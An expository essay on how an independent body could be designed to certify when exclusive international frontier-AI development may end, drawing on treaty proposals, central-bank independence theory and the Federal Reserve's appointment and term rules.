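# Independent-agency designs for a body that certifies when exclusive international AI development may end

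## Exclusive AI development and the decision to end it

An exclusive AI consortium is a proposed international project that alone would have permission to develop the most advanced artificial intelligence. Several governments would create, fund and govern it, and they would ban everyone else, including their own companies, from doing the same work. The consortium's exclusivity consists of this sole right and the ban. Supporters mostly worry about racing, in which rival developers skimp on safety because each fears the others, and they think a single project could go slowly.

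Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that most proposals to limit AI development foresee an end to the limits, because a permanent ban would give up too many of the technology's benefits. A certifying body would judge when the limits can safely end. Its members would come under pressure from states, firms and the consortium itself. Governments already shield some officials from such pressure. Central bankers, for example, often serve long fixed terms, are hard to dismiss and control their own budgets. Whether these protections would work for a certifying body depends on how well they work where governments have tried them, and on how much judging AI safety resembles setting interest rates.

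As of December 2026, no consortium or certifying body exists, and the United States and China, the two countries that would matter most to either, have agreed on very little. In September the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions," 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, "The AI arms race has a new front," 2026). Neither step restricts what anyone may build. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk, draft a far more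 ambitious US–Chinese agreement. They concede that the political will for it is missing.

### The MAGIC proposal

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes an unusually strict form of exclusive development. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI models above a set amount of computing power. Signatory states would order cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, to refuse any training run over the limit. They would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. The proposal limits computing power because officials can detect and count it.

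The consortium would work inside a single guarded facility, starting with models about as capable as those of 2023 and trying to make them provably safe. It would move on to more capable models only after succeeding, and if it could not prove a system safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. All member states would share the results. The authors expect scientific discoveries such as new medicines to come first, and perhaps, much later, profits from general-purpose systems.

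The main text of Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal sets no end date for exclusive development and no test for ending it, and it doesn't say who would decide. They want a moratorium that is "sustainable in the long-term", and the one adjustment they discuss is lowering the computing threshold as algorithms improve, which would tighten the ban. Work on powerful general systems could begin once the consortium's earlier systems "are deemed to be sufficiently safe", but they don't say who would make that judgment, and it concerns what the consortium may do next rather than when everyone else may start again. It would be unfair to make too much of these omissions, since the paper is short and also sets aside political feasibility and the details of enforcement.

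### How other proposals handle the end

One alternative is to give nobody the exclusive right. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban artificial superintelligence everywhere, defining it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would be "of unlimited duration", and the parties would meet to review it every three years. A state could withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips when it left.

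A new International Superintelligence Agency would run the treaty. Its Executive Council has fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and chooses its own chair. The Council appoints a Director-General, who heads the technical staff, by a two-thirds vote for a four-year term, renewable once. In a security emergency, the Director-General could immediately change the computing limits for thirty days, after which the Council would have to agree. The Council could also allow exceptions for activities that the Director-General deems safe, which is about as close as the text comes to naming a judge of safety. The Council can recall the Director-General at any time by a two-thirds vote, and the draft does not list permitted grounds.

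Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their proposed ban, which they intend to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They would look for a years-long record of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and an established consensus that its methods work. They would also require strong controls on misuse and "the creation of a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". Such a project would be close to a consortium, so this route would replace a general ban with an exclusive project and require a second decision about when to end the project's exclusivity. Finke assumes that other developers would stay under the old restrictions in the meantime and that the project itself would have to work out when to lift them, which would leave it to decide when its own monopoly ends.

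*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims for a response to extinction risk that would hold for at least twenty years.

The research organisation Forethought proposes a more specific deadline, based on the history of Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the US 60.1 per cent of the votes and disallowed separate regional systems. In return, the US had to promise to renegotiate. American negotiators tried to prolong the interim period for as long as their technological lead lasted, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The definitive agreements took effect in 1973, capped the US share at 40 per cent and included a procedure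 for setting up separate systems. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade before regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables took some of its business, and it became a private company in 2001. Ending Intelsat's exclusivity never required anyone to certify that competition was safe, because nobody thought it was dangerous.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to AI. Member states would ban frontier training outside the project, giving it "at least a short-term monopoly". The founding treaty would be interim, and its members would have to make definitive arrangements five years after AGI arrives or in 2045, whichever came sooner. The deadline is only for reaching an agreement, which could renew the monopoly. The plan includes an expert committee, but it would decide whether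 AGI has arrived, not whether others can safely build it. Treaty amendments would need two-thirds of the votes, and the US would hold 52 per cent, so none could pass without it. The note's author calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

Older treaties offer little guidance on when exclusive AI development may end. Helfer (2012) observes in *Terminating Treaties* that most international agreements contain provisions on how the parties can end their relationship. But Finke examined eight treaties, on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for deciding that its purpose had been achieved. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave while the problem remains.

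Finke's own recommendation is the closest to a certifying body, although it concerns a cap on computing power for all signatories rather than a consortium. The signatory states would accept the cap for five years and meanwhile set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it and determine when the world has met them. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the signatories could not agree on them in time, they could extend the cap by two years or let it expire. Finke wants the signatories to approve the conditions because an organisation acting alone might set them too loosely or too strictly.

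The two arrangements also have different default rules. If the signatories do nothing, the ban stays in place under the treaty of unlimited duration, but the cap lapses under Finke's plan.

### Two ways to be wrong

Ending exclusive development on a fixed date is much simpler than having a body judge when to end it, but a date is a poor guide to whether the danger has passed. Finke graded seven kinds of exit condition against four criteria. A fixed time limit did well on verifiability, because anyone can check the date, but badly on accuracy, because the danger may be undiminished when the date arrives. Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's readiness for advanced AI, scored high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability. These are one researcher's rough grades, but the trade-off is hard to avoid, because somebody has to interpret evidence to apply a condition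 that tracks the danger closely.

A certifying body would do that interpreting, and it could err in either direction. If it ended exclusivity too early, many developers would start building systems that nobody could yet control or defend against. Scher and colleagues fear that such systems would permanently disempower humanity and plausibly cause its extinction, which no later ruling could correct. Less extreme cases are also hard to reverse, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models.

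If the body ended exclusivity too late, the harm would build up less visibly. People would go without medicines and economic growth that wider development might have brought. Forethought lists reduced innovation and the concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks of a centralised project, and Hausenloy and colleagues accept that many separate research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one. Delay can also be dangerous. Finke expects states to be more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, and Scher and colleagues imagine leaders weighing the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

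For anyone who takes the extinction risk seriously, ending exclusivity too early is a much worse mistake than ending it too late, though it is hard to decide how much certainty to require first. Officials will tend to delay if they expect to be blamed for a disaster after an early release but not for a cure that arrives ten years late. Exclusivity could therefore outlast its justification without anyone on the body acting in bad faith.

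Many people would encourage delay in ending exclusive development. The consortium's staff would have computing power that no one else could legally use, and under the MAGIC plan non-compete clauses would stop them from doing similar work after they left. Leading member states would want to keep favourable terms for as long as possible, as American negotiators did with Intelsat. Forethought's proposal would have the project contract out its development work, and the companies with those contracts would not welcome new competitors. Other people would press for delay because they believed the danger had not passed. Finke notes that someone determined to keep the restrictions could even instigate AI incidents to make relaxing them look unsafe.

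Excluded states and firms would press for exclusive development to end. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which lets a few states keep nuclear weapons while the rest give them up, had an initial term of 25 years. Before that term ran out in 1995, Third World countries that objected to the division asserted that the treaty would expire automatically. Graham disputed this reading in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, and the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. Firms would have money at stake, and Finke expects them to work hard to meet the letter of any exit condition, whatever its purpose. A leading member state that had favored exclusivity might also change sides if it saw an outsider catching up and wanted its own companies free to build.

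### What independence means

An independent agency is a public body that makes decisions without taking orders from elected politicians. Political scientists also call it a non-majoritarian institution. For example, the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, sets interest rates without the approval of the president or Congress. An agency's insulation is the set of rules that make it hard for outsiders to reward, punish or replace its decision-makers.

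An agency can be independent in some respects and not others. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), by the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer, draws the standard distinction between goal independence and instrument independence. Goal independence is the freedom to choose the aim. The European Central Bank has a good deal of it, because the EU treaties make price stability its main objective but the bank itself decided that this means 2 per cent inflation. Instrument independence is the freedom to choose how to pursue an aim that others have set, or to judge whether that aim has been met. The Bank of England has had this since 1997, when the government began setting the inflation target and leaving the bank to choose the interest rate it thinks will meet it.

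A certifying body with goal independence would set its own test of whether AI is safe enough. A body with only instrument independence would apply a test that the member states had written. Finke's organisation falls somewhere between the two, since it would draft the test but the states would have to accept it.

Legal independence is written into a statute or treaty, such as the EU treaty article that forbids European Central Bank officials to take instructions from any government. Practical independence is what officials have in fact, and it can be much weaker. Before the 1972 election, President Richard Nixon pressed the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, for easier money, and White House recordings captured some of the conversations. Economists still argue about how far Burns gave way, and the question can't be answered from the Federal Reserve Act, which left interest rates to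 the bank throughout.

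## The argument for putting a decision beyond politicians' reach

One obvious reason to keep interest rates away from politicians is that some will want a boom before an election, as Nixon did. Economists have a less obvious reason, which applies even to honest politicians who want only what the public wants. The best promise to make today may be one that the same government will be tempted to break later, a problem called time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that such a government can do worse by choosing the best available action at every moment than by binding itself to a rule. The committee that awarded Kydland and Prescott the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics saw the same problem in many kinds of policy, including taxation.

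### Why good intentions are not enough

One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. But people can see that it will want to protect the houses once they are there, so they build anyway, and the government pays for the dams. Paying is its best choice at that point, but it still ends up with houses it didn't want and a bill for protecting them. A law against building on the plain would have avoided both.

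Patents raise the same difficulty. Once somebody has invented a drug, the public gains most if any manufacturer can copy it. A government that reasoned this way about each new drug would never honour a patent, and companies would stop looking for drugs. Kydland and Prescott also suspected that investors in the 1970s were reluctant to put money into new sources of oil because they expected price controls.

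In each case the official's calculation leaves out what people did earlier because they foresaw the decision. By the time the official decides, those actions cannot be changed. Kydland and Prescott stress that such officials need not be "stupid or evil". They need not be short-sighted either, since they may weigh every future consequence correctly. The problem is that nobody can make future officials take account of how expectations of their decisions affect what people do today.

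The member states of an AI consortium could face the same temptation. Suppose they persuade other countries to accept a ban on frontier development by promising to end exclusivity once AI is safe enough. By then, they will already have benefited from the other countries' restraint, and they may prefer keeping the monopoly to honouring the promise. Countries that foresee this will be slower to accept the ban.

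### How the inflation problem works

The most influential application is to inflation. Kydland and Prescott sketched it, and Barro and Gordon's *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (1981) developed it into an account of how governments behave in practice. The version below uses the simple quadratic form that became standard.

Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation that the public expects. Let y be output, measured in percentage points above or below the level the economy can sustain, and let ε be a random shock, such as a jump in oil prices, that averages zero. Then

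y = π − πᵉ + ε.

Output rises when inflation is higher than people expected, because employers and workers have already fixed wages. Higher prices reduce the real value of those wages, so firms hire more.

The authority that controls inflation wants to minimise the loss

L = ½[π² + w(y − k)²].

The authority dislikes both inflation and output that falls short of a target k, and w is the weight it gives to output relative to inflation. The target is above zero, meaning that the authority wants more output than the economy can sustain. This can be reasonable, because income taxes, for example, may discourage work and hold employment below the level that would be best for everyone.

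The public fixes wages first, then the shock arrives, and then the authority chooses inflation. At that point it has to take πᵉ as given. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

π = w(πᵉ + k − ε)/(1 + w).

The public can work this out too. Since the shock averages zero, the inflation people should expect satisfies πᵉ = w(πᵉ + k)/(1 + w), which gives πᵉ = wk. Output is then y = ε/(1 + w), which also averages zero. Average inflation is therefore wk, which economists call the inflation bias, with no gain in average output.

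With w = 1, k = 2 and no shocks, the loss is ½(0 + 4) = 2 if the authority promises zero inflation, the public believes it and the authority keeps its word. But when the public expects zero inflation, the authority does better by choosing 1 per cent, which raises output by a point and cuts the loss to ½(1 + 1) = 1. The public anticipates this and expects higher inflation. If people expect 1 per cent, the authority will choose 1.5, and if they expect 1.5, it will choose 1.75. The process stops at 2 per cent, where the harm from slightly more inflation would equal the benefit of the extra output. The loss is then ½(4 + 4) = 4, twice the loss under a promise that everyone could rely on.

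Concern for its reputation can keep the authority from breaking its promise. In the example, cheating saves 1 unit of loss this year. If the public responds by expecting 2 per cent next year, the authority loses 2 units next year, so it will keep its promise if it cares at least half as much about next year as about this one. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out an example in which reputation gives results between those of a broken promise and those of a perfect rule. The results are closer to those of a broken promise when the authority discounts the future heavily, as a politician facing an election in six months might. Reputation is also an unreliable restraint, because it depends on how the public reacts, and the public could react in many ways.

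### A delegate who cares less about output

Kydland and Prescott wanted governments to follow simple rules, so that anyone could see a departure. They suggested that Congress might legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only after two years. They did not propose handing decisions to independent officials, an idea that owes most to Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985).

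One reason to delegate decisions is that nobody can write rules in advance for every event. Milton Friedman wanted the US constitution to fix the growth of the money supply. Rogoff (2021) points out in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* that this would have been a mistake, because Friedman did not foresee how changes in payment systems would make the demand for money unstable. A vaguer rule that allows exceptions for emergencies would tempt governments to declare emergencies to avoid following it.

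Rogoff's remedy is to let somebody who dislikes inflation more than society does make the decision. If society has w = 1 and k = 2, as before, and appoints a delegate whose w is 0.25, the bias falls from 2 points to 0.5. But the delegate also does less to steady the economy. Under the formula for output, the authority offsets a share w/(1 + w) of any shock, which is 50 per cent for society's weight and 20 per cent for the delegate's. If a shock threatens to cut output by 2 points, an authority with society's preferences lets output fall by 1 point and inflation rise to 3 per cent, while the delegate lets output fall by 1.6 points and inflation rise to 0.9 per cent.

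Whether the exchange is worth making depends on how large the shocks usually are. The table gives society's average loss, measured by society's own weights, for shocks with standard deviations of 1 point and 5 points.

| Delegate's weight on output (w) | Average inflation | Share of shock offset | Society's loss, small shocks | Society's loss, large shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society) | 2 | 50% | 4.25 | 10.25 |
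| 0.25 | 0.5 | 20% | 2.47 | 10.63 |
| 0 (cares only about inflation) | 0 | 0% | 2.50 | 14.50 |

With small shocks, the delegate who puts a weight of 0.25 on output does best, and even one who ignores output does far better than no delegation. With large shocks, the 0.25 delegate does slightly worse than an authority with society's own preferences, and one who ignores output does much worse. Rogoff proved that the ideal delegate always gives inflation more weight than society does, but never all the weight. Hughes Hallett and Proske (2018), in *Conservative central banks*, used the model to calculate that a central banker should be almost twice as averse to inflation as society, and less so in countries whose output is more volatile.

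The government will sometimes regret appointing the central banker. Rogoff's 1986 paper *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* describes a Congress that sincerely complains about high interest rates, because once workers have settled their wages it would prefer more inflation. Congress still reappoints the central banker, because doing so keeps inflation expectations low for the next year.

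Carl Walsh, and Torsten Persson with Guido Tabellini, proposed to remove the bias without weakening the response to shocks, using a contract that fines the central banker in proportion to inflation. *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (Rotondi 2000) sets out the result. In the notation used here, a fine of wk for each point of inflation brings average inflation to zero, and the central banker still offsets half of every shock if w is 1. In theory this is better than Rogoff's solution, but somebody has to set the fine correctly and keep imposing it.

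### Other reasons to delegate

Governments also delegate for reasons other than making their promises credible. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, list three. Specialists may know more about a technical subject, an agency can fill in detailed rules while politicians set the general terms, and politicians may want someone else to take the blame for unpopular decisions.

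Expertise is the most respectable of these. *Institutions for Monetary Stability*, a study of central bank design, argues for specialists on the grounds that economic understanding advances and an independent bank can apply new knowledge quickly. But specialists need a reason to keep learning. Eggertsson and Le Borgne (2005) model a technocrat who puts more effort into the task than an elected politician would because the technocrat has no election to worry about. The drawback is that the public may be stuck for years with someone who turns out to be incompetent.

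The need for expertise alone justifies less insulation than the inflation argument does. A government that lacks knowledge can hire advisers and keep the decision, and if it trusts them it will usually follow their advice. The wish to shift blame justifies even less, since the agency only has to look independent. A government that delegates for this reason may keep giving orders in private, and it benefits if the agency is independent in law but not in practice.

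In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), the political scientist Terry Moe gave a less flattering explanation of why agencies are hard to control. A party in power knows that its opponents will eventually win an election and take over any agency it has created. Moe called this political uncertainty. To protect its policy, the party ties the agency down with detailed procedures or moves it out of the next government's reach, even if the agency then works less well.

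The government in the inflation model limits its own future choices, and the public as a whole gains. Moe's party instead limits the choices of its opponents, who may have won an election by promising to do the opposite. An outsider reading only the statute could not easily tell which of these motives was behind it. A government that believed in exclusive AI development might likewise insulate a certifying body mainly to stop its successors from ending exclusivity.

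The political scientist Giandomenico Majone put credibility at the centre of the case for delegation (Majone 1996, *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility: Why Democracies Need Non-Majoritarian Institutions*). Elections change governments, so a government's promise has little credibility beyond its own term. Majone's remedy, as Thatcher and Stone Sweet describe it, is for politicians with a serious commitment problem to appoint a trustee. Unlike an ordinary agent, whose limits politicians can adjust, a trustee receives broad authority more or less permanently and may even govern the people who appointed it. The European Court of Justice is a trustee when it interprets the EU treaties, because its rulings bind the governments that signed the treaties. It is closer to an agent when it interprets ordinary EU legislation, because legislators can rewrite the law if they dislike a ruling.

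Thatcher and Stone Sweet measure an agency's freedom as the powers politicians give it minus the controls they keep. They expect politicians to grant more power and keep weaker controls when they want to commit themselves to a policy than when they want to keep their options open. A certifying body would therefore need much less protection from politicians if its job were to supply expert advice than if its job were to make a promise believable.

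### What the argument assumes

The case for an independent central bank rests on five premises, and a decision such as certifying that AI is safe enough may not satisfy all of them.

1. The politician's bias has a known direction. An authority with k above zero always leans towards too much inflation, so society knows to appoint someone who leans the other way. If politicians leaned towards inflation in some years and against it in others, the same appointment would sometimes make matters worse.
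2. Society agrees on the aim. Kydland and Prescott assume an "agreed-upon, fixed social objective function", and Rogoff's delegate is an improvement only by the standard of such a function. Without one, choosing a delegate means choosing whose aims will prevail.
3. The public can measure performance. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, so people soon learn whether the central bank is keeping its promise. A fine proportional to inflation also needs a number to multiply.
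4. Decisions recur. The bias would arise in a single decision, but a central bank that decides many times can build a reputation, learn from its errors and correct them. The government also has a reason to leave it alone, because it wants low expectations again next year.
5. The delegation is hard to revoke. The central bank must be able to hold out for at least as long as the wage agreements that people made while relying on it.

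The economist Bennett McCallum doubts that there is a bias to correct. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), he argues that nothing compels a central bank to behave like the authority in the model. A bank chooses how strongly to respond to recessions separately from how much money to create on average, so it can fight every recession and still avoid excessive inflation. In the notation above, such a bank would set k to zero, and then wk is zero however much the bank cares about output. McCallum has a point, because the whole bias comes from the assumption that the authority aims for more output than the economy can sustain. *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, finds a large welfare loss from the lack of commitment in a more realistic model of the economy, but it too assumes that the bank gives in to the temptation, so it can't settle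 how often central banks do.

### Can the government take the power back?

McCallum's other objection is more damaging. The government that would like to create surprise inflation also created the central bank and can change its charter. If a promise about inflation is worthless because the government will want to break it, a promise to leave the central bank alone ought to be worthless too. McCallum writes that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the inconsistency. Referees of Rogoff's 1985 paper had already made this complaint, commenting that an independent central bank was a veil that the government could strip away whenever it liked.

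Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, turned the objection into mathematics. In Jensen's model the government announces a contract that fines the central banker for inflation, and the public then sets wages. After that, the government can change the contract, but it pays a cost that grows with the square of the change. Let c be the weight of that cost. Using Rotondi's restatement of the model, and with output responding to surprise inflation as above, average inflation is

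wk/(1 + c(1 + w)²).

With w = 1 and k = 2, inflation is 2/(1 + 4c) per cent. If changing the contract costs nothing (c = 0), inflation is 2 per cent, the same as if the government had never delegated. It falls to 0.4 per cent if c is 1 and to about 0.05 per cent if c is 10, but reaches zero only if c is infinite. McCallum is therefore right about delegation that a government can revoke at no cost, but a moderate cost of c = 1 removes four-fifths of the bias.

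Jensen also found that a cost of revocation makes it harder for reputation alone to sustain perfect behaviour. Without delegation, the government in the example keeps a zero-inflation promise if it gives next year at least 50 per cent of the weight it gives this year. With delegation and c equal to 1, it must give next year at least about 83 per cent. The government has less to fear from cheating under the contract, because a loss of trust would raise inflation to 0.4 per cent instead of 2. Rotondi replies that Jensen leaves out the central banker, who may also want a reputation for low inflation. If that reputation counts, costs that are high but finite can be enough to make the best policy believable.

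These results don't establish what deters a government from taking back control, and the most convincing answer is delay. Surprise inflation works only on people who have already fixed their wages and prices. If amending the central bank's charter takes two years and most wage agreements last one, workers will have renegotiated before the government gets control. In the 1986 paper, Rogoff argued that a central bank's charter can help even if the legislature may revoke it, provided that revocation takes time. In the United States, a bill has to get through committee hearings and debate. Kydland and Prescott's two-year wait before new rules take effect works the same way.

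Procedures can delay a move to overrule a central bank only if someone who opposes the move uses them, as Rogoff conceded. If every legislator wanted to overrule the bank, nobody would ask for another hearing. Central banks usually have defenders with money at stake, because surprise inflation helps debtors and hurts creditors. The economist Adam Posen went further, arguing that independence achieves little without a coalition committed to protecting it, above all in the financial industry. Rotondi reports that Posen's evidence is controversial, but the claim fits Rogoff's reasoning well.

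Delegation is more credible if reversing it is public as well as slow. A government that publicly repeals a central bank's independence statute warns people to expect inflation, so the inflation no longer surprises them. A secret arrangement gives no such warning, and Maurice Obstfeld and Rogoff pointed out that a government could privately compensate a central banker for the penalties in the official contract. In some later models, delegation makes promises more credible when the public can observe its terms, even if it can't fully observe the policy. Jensen responded that these models assume away the problem of secret arrangements.

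Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) argue that political institutions make a delegation difficult to revoke because they can slow the change, reduce the gains from it or block it altogether. They consider the European Central Bank an example of credible delegation. Its independence is in the EU treaties, and amending them requires every member state to agree, so no single government can take back control of interest rates except by leaving. An ordinary statute protects independence much less, since one parliamentary majority may be enough to repeal it.

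Governments can also respond to an independent central bank without changing its charter. Martin (2015), in *Debt, Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, models a government that reacts to greater independence by running larger deficits. Inflation falls at first, then rises again as the debt accumulates. A strict inflation target does better in this model because it lowers inflation permanently and protects the budget from political distortion.

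The record of attempts to take power back gives some support to both sides. *Reversing delegation* (Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni, 2022) draws together studies of courts, central banks and regulators in Europe, Africa and Latin America. Even where political attacks were strong, elected officials had not made widespread and lasting cuts to these bodies' powers, and had often extended them. This is consistent with formal revocation being difficult. But politicians who wanted to curb a body often ignored its decisions or made fuller use of controls they already had. For example, without having to amend a treaty, the United States set out to paralyse the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, by blocking the appointment of its judges.

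## Terms of office and appointment rules

A state could steer a certifying body without amending its founding treaty or defying its rulings. It could wait for seats to fall vacant, then fill them with its own people or keep them empty. Rules about terms and appointments are the usual protection against both.

### What a long single term does

An official who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever can grant it, and the appointer can exploit that hope without mentioning it. A non-renewable term removes this incentive. If the term also outlasts the appointer's time in office, the appointer will not be there to enforce any understanding they reached. Staggered terms, which end in different years, stop one government from replacing all the members at once.

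The Federal Reserve's board has seven governors who serve 14-year terms, with one term ending on 31 January of every even-numbered year. Congress lengthened the terms from ten years to twelve in 1933 and to fourteen in 1935, when it also barred governors from reappointment after a full term. According to the Federal Reserve's website, these arrangements are meant to protect the board from day-to-day political pressure. The protection is incomplete because someone who takes over the rest of a departed governor's term may be reappointed to a full one, and so has a reason to please the president.

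A non-renewable term also can't stop an official from thinking about the next job. US law bars Federal Reserve governors from working for member banks for two years after they leave office, unless they complete a full term. This makes a bank's offer less tempting and gives governors a reason to stay. For a certifying body, the main concern would be job offers from the consortium's contractors and from companies waiting to compete with them.

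The six members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve single eight-year terms. The leaders of the euro countries choose them together by a weighted majority, and those leaders take and leave office at different times. If a single president made the appointments, eight-year terms would do little to protect the board's independence.

### Counting seats

Suppose a body has N seats with terms of T years, ending at regular intervals. An appointer who stays in office for t years will fill about

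N × t / T

of the seats. A four-year US president therefore fills 7 × 4 / 14 = 2 of the Federal Reserve's seven seats. For a certifying body with nine members and nine-year terms, the answer is 9 × 4 / 9 = 4, one short of a majority.

| Seats | Term (years) | Needed for a majority | Filled in 4 years | Filled in 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (Federal Reserve) | 14 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
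| 9 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 9 | 18 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

An appointer wins a majority through ordinary turnover after about half a term, almost regardless of the body's size. To prevent this, terms need to be more than twice as long as anyone is likely to hold the power of appointment.

These figures assume that nobody leaves early. If one member of the nine-member body resigned with years left to serve, the same four-year appointer would fill five seats instead of four, which is a majority, and two such resignations would bring the total to six. Federal Reserve governors have rarely completed their terms in recent decades, according to *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now* (Irwin, 2026). If they stayed seven years on average, a president would make about four appointments in four years, twice what the statute seems to allow. Wim Duisenberg, the European Central Bank's first president, left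 after about five years of an eight-year term. When he was appointed, France was pressing for its own candidate, and he told governments that he would not serve the whole term.

The formula also assumes that the appointer eventually leaves. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, longer than all but the two longest terms in the table. A member state with a permanent right to name one of the nine members never leaves. Staggering terms does not reduce that state's influence, but limiting members to a single term still helps, because the member it names does not depend on it for reappointment.

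Staggering is also weakest at the start, when the founders fill every seat together. The European Central Bank gave its first board members terms of four to eight years so that later vacancies would fall at different times. If a certifying body's first nine members had terms of one to nine years, four would still be serving just after the fifth anniversary. If the decision to end exclusivity came within a few years, the founders would have chosen most of the people making it. Drawing lots for the longest terms would at least keep the founders from giving them to favourites.

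### A chair with a separate term

The Federal Reserve's chair serves a four-year term that a president can renew, which restores some of the pressure that the governors' 14-year term removes. The chair also serves a separate term as governor. Kevin Warsh became chair on 22 May 2026. His term as chair ends in May 2030 and his term as governor ends in January 2040, according to the Federal Reserve's *Kevin Warsh takes oath of office as chairman* (2026).

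Modern chairs have left the board when their terms as chair ended. Hackley (1970), in the memorandum *Should the Composition of the Board of Governors be Changed*, foresaw that a chair whom the president did not reappoint might prefer to resign from the board. This custom gives a president who appoints a new chair an extra seat to fill.

Federal Reserve chairs usually leave the board when their term as chair ends. Jerome Powell's term as chair ended on 15 May 2026, but the term as governor runs to 31 January 2028, and in April Powell announced a decision to stay on the board for "a period of time to be determined". Powell did so because of a series of legal attacks on the central bank, Axios reported in *Powell to remain as Fed governor, denying Trump a key vacancy* (2026). The Justice Department had issued subpoenas over the renovation of the bank's headquarters. A judge quashed them twice,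 finding that the investigation was meant to push Powell into cutting interest rates or resigning. Prosecutors then closed the case but kept the option of reopening it. The last former chair to stay on was Marriner Eccles, who remained a governor from 1948 to 1951.

As the formula predicts, Donald Trump's second term covers two scheduled vacancies, one in January 2026 and Powell's in January 2028. Warsh took the first seat, which left the board with three Trump appointees, three Biden appointees and Powell, by the count in CBS News' *How much sway will newly sworn-in Fed Chair Kevin Warsh really have* (2026). By staying on the board instead of leaving, as is customary, Powell delayed Trump's chance to name a fourth governor, and so a majority, by up to 20 months. Even a majority of appointees would not have guaranteed a majority of votes for Trump's policy, since Trump first made Powell chair.

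Control of the Federal Reserve Board brings more influence over interest rates than the governors' seven of the twelve votes on the rate-setting committee suggest. Presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks cast the other five votes. Their own banks' boards hire them for five-year terms, but the governors must approve them.

Powell's decision had costs too. Powell's term as chair expired a week before Warsh took the oath, so the board made Powell temporary chair. Two governors, Bowman and Miran, refused to support this because it had no time limit, though they would have accepted up to a month (Bowman and Miran, 2026, *Statement by Vice Chair for Supervision Michelle W. Bowman*). Trump went on pressing for the seat. On 30 September, after a report by the bank's inspector general, Trump wrote that Powell should "be forced to resign" and told the attorney general to investigate (Heltman,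 2026, *Trump says IG report means Powell must be 'forced to resign'*). Irwin suggests that Powell and two of the Biden appointees may feel freer to leave now that Democrats have won the Senate and can reject replacements they distrust. Governors who time their departures by who will choose their successors are making political judgments, even if their motives are good.

A certifying body could avoid most of this by giving its chair the same term as chair and as a member, as the European Central Bank does with its president, or by letting the members elect their own chair.

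### Who appoints

Every method of appointment lets somebody fill a body with allies or leave its seats empty. When one executive appoints, the same person can do both. Britain's finance minister, the chancellor, chooses the four outside members of the Bank of England's nine-member rate-setting committee for renewable three-year terms. A chancellor who serves four years will have appointed or reappointed all four. Members of Parliament question the appointees but have no veto. Appointment by one executive is quick, and voters know whom to blame for a bad choice or an empty seat.

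If a legislature has to confirm the executive's choices, packing the body requires both to agree, but either can leave its seats empty. The US Senate confirmed Warsh with only one Democratic vote, John Fetterman's. After the November 2026 elections, Irwin expects a Democratic Senate to block any nominee it considers too close to the administration. Under the Federal Reserve Act, governors whose terms have expired stay until a successor takes office, so Powell could lawfully remain after January 2028 if the Senate confirmed nobody for the seat.

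Appointment by consensus among several states protects best against packing but also makes it easiest to starve the body of members, since every state has a veto. Majority voting reduces the second danger. In 2012 a seat on the European Central Bank's executive board stood empty for about six months while the European Parliament objected to the lack of women on the board. The governments had to consult the Parliament but did not need its consent, and they eventually appointed their candidate, Yves Mersch, by majority. In a consortium, however, majority voting would let a bloc of states with enough votes pack the body over the others' objections.

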